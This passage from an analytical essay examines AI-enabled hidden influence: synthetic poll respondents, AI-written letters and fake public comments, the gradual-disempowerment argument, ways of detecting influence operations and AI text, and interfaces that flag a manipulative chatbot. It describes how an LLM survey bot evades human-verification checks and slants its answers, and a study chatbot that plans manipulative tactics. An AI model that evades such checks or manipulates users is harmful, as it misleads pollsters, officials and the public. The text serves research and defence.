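The posts dated from 2016 and covered only one topic, so Grok may behave differently on other posts. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have known that it would favour one side. But X controls the wording, and a company that wanted such a bias could create it by adding one sentence.

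## Influence on the institutions that listen to the public

A city council that wants to know what residents think of a new bus lane can commission a poll, read its letters or invite comments on its website. Someone who faked enough poll answers, letters or comments could mislead the council about public opinion and change its decision without changing any resident's mind.

This kind of influence can work without being strong or reaching many people. Most residents never write to an official, so a few dozen forged letters can outnumber the real ones. Officials don't know who really wrote the letters, and residents have nothing to notice because nobody has tried to persuade them.

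### How many false answers reverse a poll

Suppose a pollster collects 1,000 answers about the bus lane, and real residents favour it by 52% to 48%. A program supplies some of the answers, all of them against the lane. In the table, the remaining answers still split 52 to 48.

| Synthetic answers out of 1,000 | For the bus lane | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| 20 | 51.0% | 49.0% |
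| 39 | just under 50% | just over 50% |
| 60 | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| 100 | 46.8% | 53.2% |

It takes 39 synthetic answers, or 3.9% of the total, to reverse the result. If the lead among real answers is m, a synthetic share of m/(1 + m) produces a tie. That share is 0.04/1.04, or about 3.8%, for a four-point lead and about 9.1% for a ten-point lead.

A careful council wouldn't rely on a single 52–48 poll, since chance alone can move a poll of this size by about three points either way. It might average several polls, which reduces chance errors but doesn't help if the same program has answered all of them. Pollsters also give extra weight to groups that are under-represented in their sample, so if young men rarely answer, a program that claims to be a young man may count as two people.

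### A program that passes for a respondent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that can answer online surveys while posing as a person. It gives a language model an invented person to play, with an age, income, education and home state, and records earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It pauses as if reading, moves the mouse and makes typing mistakes. It made ten errors in 6,000 attempts at the questions that researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. Other checks ask for something that is easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, and the program declined 97.7% of those tasks.

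When Westwood told the program to favour the Republicans, the share of its invented respondents who chose the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. They still reported about the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked the political balance of the sample would have seen nothing odd.

Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false respondents would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. He did not put false answers into a real poll, and anyone who tried would need accounts that the polling company then selected. Westwood thinks polls that choose people by random telephone number or home address are probably immune.

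Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than lasting in a panel, the pool of people who have signed up to take a company's surveys. Panel companies can compare an account's answers over time, check its device and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check his results. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. The point about panels is still good, and Westwood's experiments don't address it.

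### How many respondents are machines

Two studies that tried to count AI respondents got very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged answers looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Only 2.4% of people who took the tests in person failed.

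Prolific funded the first study and built its detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't released the detector. The 125 surveys also came from only five systems, and a program designed to evade the detector might get past it.

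The second study may have caught some real people who asked a chatbot for help, which seems to be common. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with such a question. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer is still a person with an opinion, although the answer may not express it well.

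If the true share of machines among survey respondents is 1%, they could reverse a lead of only about one point, and only if they all took the same side. People who cheat on surveys for the payment have no particular reason to coordinate their answers that way.

False respondents could also distort the research on persuasion, much of which uses paid participants recruited online. Random assignment would put about the same number of them in each group. The measured effect would be too small if they ignored the chatbot or the biased text, and too large if they gave the researchers the result they seemed to want. A program could do the latter by first identifying the study's purpose, which Westwood's program did at least 84% of the time in a repeat of a well-known experiment on support for attacking another country.

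### Letters to legislators

A letter takes more effort than a poll answer, so officials may treat it as a sign that someone cares. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether machine-written letters would get the same response as human ones. In 2020 they sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. The emails took positions on six issues, including guns, taxes and policing. Students wrote half of them, and GPT-3, trained on student examples, wrote the other half.

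The researchers' account for Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that legislators' reply rates to machine-written and human-written letters differed by only about two percentage points, with no difference on three of the six issues. Legislators have little reason to answer a letter they think is fake, so most of them probably took the machine-written letters for real. Some offices may also send every writer a standard reply without reading closely. Either way, a reply doesn't show that the letter affected a vote.

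Current language models are much stronger than GPT-3 and would probably do at least as well. The students' letters are a fair standard of comparison, but students are strangers to most of these legislators. A letter from a long-standing constituent who mentions a closed bridge on her way to work might be harder to imitate.

### The net neutrality comments

Fake public comments don't require a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, planned to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. The commission received more than 22 million public comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

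Fake comments came from both sides. About 8.5 million supporting repeal came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry, which had paid other firms more than $4 million to collect comments. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), the Attorney General found no evidence that the internet providers knew directly of the fraud. On the other side, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

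The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, because the commission's chairman already supported repeal. But they made the total number of comments useless as a measure of public opinion. Anyone who wanted to know what the public thought had to find about 4 million real comments among 22 million.

### Comments to regulators in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its agenda items usually attract a few comments, but this plan drew more than 20,000 opposing emails. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns. Insiders at the agency said the emails almost certainly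 influenced the board, which rejected the plan.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied that AI had written the letters. He had earlier said that the campaign contacted more than half a million people. If so, one message for every 25 people contacted would account for all the letters, which is a plausible response rate for a real campaign. But when the agency asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written to it, only five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the letters. Clevinger suggested that those three had forgotten.

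Three denials justify an investigation, but five replies can't show what share of the 20,000 emails were sent without consent. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it describes all the emails as fake.

The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. The board rejected the plan 7–5, so two members would have had to switch sides for it to pass. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court. The consultant who ran the campaign said almost 40 local governments had also opposed the plan.

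A smaller case in the San Francisco Bay Area has better evidence of forgery. The same opinion article describes a San Francisco Chronicle investigation into dozens of comments on clean air rules, which a business-backed group had submitted through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. Ten residents said they had not sent the messages in their names. In North Carolina, officials who checked emails supporting a gas pipeline found that several of the supposed senders knew nothing about them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in some American communities are also receiving large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

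### Consent matters more than who wrote the words

In the California and North Carolina cases, it is unclear how much of the text AI wrote. For an official who wants to know what residents think, this matters less than whether the residents agreed to send the text.

| How the letter came about | What it tells the official |
|---|---|
| A resident writes it herself | Her opinion, and that she cared enough to write |
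| AI drafts it, and she reads and approves it | Her opinion, but less about how much she cares |
| A campaign sends it in her name without asking | Nothing about her opinion |
| A program invents both her and the letter | Nothing about anyone's opinion |

A nurse who speaks little English may need AI to help her write a letter explaining how a new rule affects her patients, and a council that discarded it would lose a real opinion. A program that detects AI writing could flag her letter and miss a forged one that a person typed. Contacting a sample of senders, as the air district did, is a better check, although it works poorly when so few reply.

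AI makes forged letters harder to spot because it can word each one differently. Officials could once recognise an organised campaign when hundreds of people sent the same paragraph. Even letters sent with the signer's consent can misrepresent that person slightly, since AI rewriting tends to shift the opinion in a text, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found with social media posts.

### A comment count that anyone could inflate

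In July 2026, news reports said a proposal to give political appointees more power over federal research grants had drawn nearly 500,000 comments; the official count was 496,769 (McKenzie, 2026). According to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026), the real number was a little over 164,000. The government's website asked people who attached a file how many others they represented, and added any answer up to 999,999 to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on another proposal, its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The government removed the question in September.

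The inflated count probably didn't mislead anyone about which side was more popular. An analysis published in Tech Policy Press found that 94% of about 51,000 of the comments opposed the proposal. On a more evenly divided issue, a campaign could have used the same flaw to make a small response look like a national outcry.

American law gives federal agencies some protection against mass-produced comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that agencies don't have to consider how many comments they receive, and that distinct arguments matter more legally. In principle, 10,000 copies of one argument count no more than a single copy. But a language model could produce 10,000 arguments that differ just enough that staff would have to read them all. Published comments on the site have already risen from an average of about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 to 1.52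 million a year from 2016 to 2025.

Elected officials may still care how many letters they receive, since each could represent a vote. If they start to assume that most letters are fake, they may ignore the real ones too. A campaign of forged letters could then weaken the public's influence even if the forgeries persuaded nobody.

### Gradual disempowerment

Honest polls and letters matter only if institutions have a reason to act on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could weaken that reason without deceiving anyone. Their argument has roughly five steps:

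1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI gradually becomes better or cheaper than people at much of this work. Organisations that keep using people fall behind competitors that don't.
3. As organisations need people less, people lose bargaining power. A strike, for example, achieves little if machines can do the work.
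4. Institutions increasingly respond to whatever still provides their money and security, even if most people want something else.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes it harder for people to regain control.

Suppose a city gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on residents' wages and 10% from data centres. If bad schools drive families away, the city loses most of its income, so the mayor has a strong reason to improve them. Twenty years later, wages provide 15% and data centres 65%. The residents still want better schools, and an accurate poll shows this. Nobody has lied to the mayor or the residents, but if she has to choose between a school and a power line for a new data centre, the power line now brings in more revenue.

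Each decision to automate could look sensible. A tax office saves money by replacing clerks with software, and a company saves money by automating its warehouse. Kulveit and colleagues think people's combined loss of influence could become permanent and be a catastrophe for humanity. As in "The Evitable Conflict", people keep their official positions while control passes to machines, but in their scenario no person or AI has to intend the outcome.

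### Objections to the argument

People who lose their economic value don't automatically lose their political power. Politicians court retired people because they vote. Many democracies have also replaced conscript armies with much smaller professional forces, and their citizens kept the vote. In the example of the city, only the residents can vote the mayor out at the next election.

This objection is serious because it means economic need is only one reason governments listen. But voting rights depend on people to enforce them. A government that cancels an election needs police to obey its orders and officials to keep working. If AI did those jobs, citizens would have less protection. Retired people also benefit from living among voters who still work and would object if the government stopped paying pensions. We therefore can't learn much from the past about a society in which almost nobody's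 work is needed.

Another objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, some humans will still be in control. The danger would then be that a few people hold too much power, which is bad but wouldn't disempower humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedient AI systems aren't enough, because competition restricts the owners too. A company whose head spends its profits on the public good may lose to one that spends everything on growth.

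However, societies have sometimes restrained competition. Countries have banned child labour and required paid holidays, even though both raise employers' costs. But workers often won such rules when they could threaten to strike, so these examples don't show that societies could still restrain competition after people had lost that bargaining power. A country that taxed AI companies and secured its citizens' income while it still needed their work would be in a much better position than one that waited.

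People might also notice the change and stop it. Lost jobs and falling wages are easier to see than a biased search result, so voters could demand a response long before the process was complete. But they would have to agree on one, and many of them would be enjoying cheaper goods and better services from the same systems.

### Evidence that would bear on it

No existing study can settle the argument, because it is a forecast, but its first step is a claim about how governments behave now. Countries that depend mainly on oil offer a rough test of that claim, because their governments rely less on taxing citizens. Many of them are undemocratic, which fits the argument, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Political scientists disagree about whether oil money makes governments less responsive or whether the undemocratic ones had weak institutions to begin with.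 If institutions matter more than the money, countries with strong democracies may have less to fear from AI.

More direct evidence could come from tracking how much of a government's revenue depends on people's work and how often its policies match public opinion in polls. The argument would look stronger if the two fell together in places that automated early, but not in similar places that automated later. It would look weaker if policies continued to follow opinion as closely as before. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that companies build data centres where officials already favour business over residents. They would also need polls answered by real people.

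## How hidden influence comes to light, and what silence shows

In October 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts it had linked to influence operations in Latin America. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their own work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught.

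Investigators can't count on such carelessness, but they have several ways to find hidden influence.

| Route | What it can expose | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' threat reports | Hidden sources, and sometimes their aims | Operations that use someone else's AI, and the company's own influence |
| Insiders, leaks and journalists | Aims that somebody wrote down or talked about | Biases that nobody intended |
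| Outside audits | A slant in what a system shows or says | The reason for the slant, and whether it changed anyone's mind |
| Traces in text | That a machine probably wrote something | Who used the machine, and why |
| Experiments | Effects that people don't notice | Very small effects, and who causes them outside the experiment |

### What AI companies see

An AI company can see what its users ask for, so it can connect events that look unrelated to everyone else. In one of the reports that OpenAI found, the Russian operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news outlet covered the event, a far-right Polish member of the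 European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

But the operators' own reports are poor evidence of what they achieved, because the operators, like Vicary and Cambridge Analytica, had a reason to exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* says that they also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and that OpenAI could not confirm all their claims.

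At the same time, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation, called Bogus Bylines in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, that used seven invented journalists to place articles in real outlets. In at least one case, a social network's settings showed that a supposedly Western journalist's account was based in Iran. OpenAI thought the operators were probably working for a client but could not identify the client.

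Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so they cannot show how common influence operations are. Even these selected cases often reached few people. Shivam, in *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams*, describes an operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The operation ran about 70 fake local news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but most of the articles attracted little genuine interest. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) likewise found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

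The companies rate these operations on a scale of how far they spread. OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Latin America in the second-highest category because politicians had responded to it in public. It was the first operation OpenAI had placed in that category. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better, but that it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion.

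A company sees only what happens on its own systems, so operators who download a freely available model and run it on their own computers leave no record with any AI company. A company is also unlikely to disclose in a threat report that its own chatbot favours one side.

### Insiders, leaks and journalists

Documents from inside an organisation can reveal its aims in its own words. In November 2026, journalists used hacked records to investigate Reliable Recent News, a site in the Russian operation Doppelgänger. The records led to about 500 people from more than 50 countries whose interviews had appeared on Russian propaganda sites, according to *A Week in Operations*, a newsletter by sergeicristo336888, who wrote part of the investigation. One was Matthew Gordon-Banks, a former British MP. In 2024, a man claiming to represent "a young German media company" approached him, and Gordon-Banks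 later appeared in at least 16 articles.

The records also exposed a network of supposedly independent news sites that a Russian government organisation coordinated. Someone who read only one of those sites could not have discovered the coordination. But a list of interviews doesn't show how many people read or believed them.

Leaks also depend on somebody knowing the secret. Christopher Wylie knew Cambridge Analytica's plans and could describe them. But if a writing tool favours one side because of the text its developers trained it on, nobody may have planned it, and there may be no incriminating memo or employee who knows about it.

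### Testing a system from outside

Audits can find a slant whether or not anyone intended it. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* describes a study by a NATO research centre in Riga, which collected 31,739 answers from four AI systems to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. The researchers counted how many answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

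For Latvia, 34.6% of answers in Russian did, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. For Sweden, the figure was 20.9% in Russian and at most 0.6% in any of the other four languages. A Latvian who asked only in Latvian would have had little reason to suspect that the answers in Russian were different.

The audit also suggested that an earlier worry about the Pravda network, whose sites seem designed to feed material to chatbots, was overstated. Only 44 of the 4,531 citations of such sources, about 1%, led to the network. The systems cited the Russian foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik far more often. Of 773 answers that drew on certain Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the main text.

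As in the FDD's test of chatbots, a citation doesn't prove that an answer repeated propaganda. The share of answers citing at least one such source also depended on the question's wording. It was 80% when the researchers asked about discrimination against Russian speakers in Latvia, and 56.7% when they asked a neutral question about minority-language rights. Like the Princeton audits of ChatGPT, the study couldn't show whether any voter had changed their mind.

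### Recognising machine-written text

Most people are bad at telling whether a machine wrote something. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions, such as online profiles, were AI-written. They were right only 50% to 52% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts and could not reliably tell human writing from that of six language models. Many of the studies reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) found the same for experts judging texts from their own field. In one study, university lecturers did slightly better than chance, recognising 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

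Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, studied why people fail to tell AI text from human text. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. People who got no feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and did worse than chance when they were most confident. They seem to have assumed that the more readable text was the human one. Those who were told the correct answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time and relied less on readability.

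Some readers are much better at spotting AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites a study in which people who used language models every day for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. So even if a fake account fools most of a forum, a member may still recognise its style. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, however, the researchers say no user raised concerns that the comments were AI-written.

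Software can now recognise AI-written text better than most people can. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single document and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of texts that were entirely AI-written, the same share as Pangram, a commercial detector. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer and another for Google DeepMind, but most of the texts came from public collections, so others can repeat the test.

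Even a low rate of false alarms matters when a detector checks many texts. Suppose AI wrote 10,000 of the million posts on a forum, and a detector catches 9,700 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.01% of the human posts, that adds 99 posts. At 0.5%, it adds 4,950, about a third of all the flagged posts. Gemini flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram considered human, though some of these may have been AI-written. Forum posts could be harder to classify because they are usually shorter than the test documents, which averaged 751 words. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that detectors trained on one collection of texts became much less accurate on other subjects and other language models.

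A person can also put a machine's ideas into their own words, as many people with opinionated writing assistants seem to have done. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas in 98% of them, and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 50 such stories. Even correctly identifying the source wouldn't show whether the AI had changed the writer's opinion or had only been useful.

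The same ability could make leaks rarer. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a scientific conference, none of which had ever been public. It recognised the reviewers from their other writing. An employee who has published a lot might hesitate to tell a reporter anonymously what her company is doing. The method would probably identify her but miss the fake neighbour, because a newly invented persona has no earlier writing to recognise.

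### Why small effects escape

Only an experiment can reliably show that something changed people's minds without their noticing, and it needs enough participants. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If about half of people say yes to a question, the number needed in each of two groups is roughly

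n = 3.92/d²

where d is the difference between the groups, so that five percentage points is 0.05. The 3.92 comes from 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 is there because chance affects both groups, 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly divided, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 392 |
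| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 |
| 0.2 points | 980,000 |

An influence can be large enough to change who governs and still be too small for almost any study to detect. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people an experiment needs to detect it. Strong influence can be detected with few people, and Smith and colleagues calculated that about 260 would be enough to test their labels on a manipulative chatbot. But a shift of half a percentage point can decide an election that would otherwise end 50.4% to 49.6%, and an experiment would need more than 300,000 people to detect that shift reliably.

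Adding participants to a study doesn't help if the influence reaches everybody at once. Suppose a company updates its chatbot on 1 March, and the new version is slightly more critical of state pensions. By May, support for state pensions has fallen by one point. A large enough poll could measure the fall but not show its cause, because a budget, a scandal and a rise in prices happened in the same weeks. People who never use the chatbot make a poor comparison group, since they are probably older and may hear its arguments from their children.

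The company could solve much of this problem by giving the update to a random half of its users first. It would still have to ask people what they think, because chat records show what they typed, not how they would vote. Outsiders can sometimes compare two countries when a product reaches one months before the other, but this comparison is weaker because the countries will differ in other ways.

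### What finding nothing shows

People who suspect a hidden campaign may treat a failed search as a sign that it is well hidden. Susan Calvin reasons a little like this in "The Evitable Conflict" when she takes the Machine's refusal to explain itself as support for her theory. Simple arithmetic shows why this reasoning is wrong.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 elections have a hidden campaign, so the probability before anyone searches is 10%. Suppose also that investigators look into all 1,000 and never find a campaign where there is none.

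| | Poor search: 80% of campaigns stay hidden | Good search: 20% stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that nobody finds | 80 | 20 |
| Elections with no campaign | 900 | 900 |
| Elections where investigators find nothing | 980 | 920 |
| Share of these that had a campaign | 80/980 = 8.2% | 20/920 = 2.2% |

Finding nothing lowers the probability of a campaign from 10% to about 8% if the search was poor, and to about 2% if it was good. If every campaign stayed hidden, the probability would remain at 10%. It can't rise above 10%, however well campaigns are hidden, as long as searches never report a campaign where there was none, because finding nothing is then at least as likely in an election without a campaign as in one with a campaign.

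Real investigators sometimes raise false alarms. Even so, their silence would be evidence of a campaign only if they raised the alarm more often when there was no campaign than when there was one, and nobody should rely on a search like that.

Several searches are better than one. If three independent teams each had a 20% chance of finding a campaign and none did, the probability would fall to about 5%. But teams that rely on the same company's data tend to miss the same campaigns, so three reports may provide little more evidence than one.

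The starting figure of 10% is invented, and people will disagree about the right one. Someone who starts at 50% would still be at 44% after the poor search found nothing. Two people can draw different conclusions from the same silence, but neither should become more suspicious because of it. The official finding on the 2026 midterms is mildly reassuring, even though the American agencies that judged foreign efforts minimal had already cut some of the offices that dealt with them.

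Finding nothing can also be informative, depending on what investigators tested. A search for fake accounts doesn't test whether a chatbot is slanted. A large experiment that finds no difference is much more informative about the question it tests, because its margin of error shows how big an effect it could have missed.

### An interface that names the tactic

Smith and colleagues tried to expose manipulation while it was happening. Their chat interface, DISARM, worked in four steps:

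1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupted the conversation. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social.
2. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic.
3. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic (flattery, for example), and explained how it might work and which hidden incentive it could serve.
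4. A summary, similar to the nutrition label on a packet of food, counted the tactics used so far.

An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat. The 12 people interviewed after trying it rarely used the panel and described the amount of information as overwhelming.

The final version cut the average shift towards the chatbot's harmful view by 12 points. But participants received the notice, the tags and the summary together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Even with all three, few people confronted the chatbot. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 40.5% just continued the conversation, 28.4% disputed what the chatbot had said, and 4.6% challenged its motives. People became about 11 points more confident in their opinion with or without the interface.

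The largest obstacle to using DISARM elsewhere is that it relied on the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and an incentive, and the interface read that choice. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would not supply this information. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The 12-point benefit is therefore what labels might achieve if somebody could build a reliable detector. The experiment also does not show how much mistaken labels would harm good advice.

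### Labels, access and the European ban

Simpler labels have had less effect. "Sponsored" tags in the bookshop experiment barely changed what people chose, and warnings that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its influence. A "written by AI" label reveals the source of a text, but not what the text is meant to achieve or how it has affected readers.

Giving researchers access to platforms could make unnoticed effects easier to find. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to elections. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under this law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But data alone would not provide a comparison group. Companies would also have to let outsiders run experiments or publish the results of their own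 experiments.

The EU's AI Act goes further and prohibits some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
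4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that secretly steered people into risky investments might well meet all four conditions. A bookshop's chatbot that talked customers into the wrong novel probably would not, because the harm is too small. A writing assistant that shifted opinions about social media would also be hard to fit under them, since an opinion isn't a decision and the harm is difficult to identify.

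The third condition is hard to prove because of the missing comparison. A man who bought a bad investment can't know what he would have done if the chatbot had been honest, and neither can a regulator who reads his conversation. An experiment could show that the chatbot changes what people choose on average. Such evidence might help, since the ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals, but a regulator would need access to the company's system to run the experiment.

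There is little enforcement to judge the ban by. It took effect in February 2025, and since August of that year companies have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Many member states missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would impose these fines, and no fine under the ban had become public by the end of 2025.

### Whether it all comes out at once

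Real influence operations have mostly come to light gradually, rather than in a single revelation as the stories assumed (assumption (e)). The Russian campaign known as Operation Overload, which imitates Western news outlets, began in September 2023. France's disinformation watchdog published findings about it in 2024, and a British think tank has separately documented its methods. Khaama Press' *Russian Network Exploited French Riots, EU Report Says* (2026) relays an internal EU assessment that the campaign was still spreading fabricated videos during the French riots of October 2026. The assessment found that the campaign had exploited the unrest, but found no evidence that the campaign had started it.

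Doppelgänger, similarly, was already notorious when it targeted the 2026 midterms, and the hacked records added hundreds of names a week after the vote. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked research institute, built with ChatGPT, that listed real experts without their agreement, including some of the Council's own. The experts could expose the false listing, but that alone would not have shown them who was behind the institute.

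The closest real cases to a single revelation are Facebook's emotion experiment and the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Each became public largely through one disclosure, because the researchers had planned to publish, knew the whole design and described it, much as the Patriots' AI explains its own plot. Operators who want to continue have no reason to disclose what they are doing.

Known cases may not be typical, since an operation that is still secret could be exposed in a day. But when no one controls the influence, nobody has a complete story to reveal. If writing tools had slowly shifted a country's opinion of nuclear power, the first public sign might be a study with a wide margin of error, which other researchers would probably dispute.
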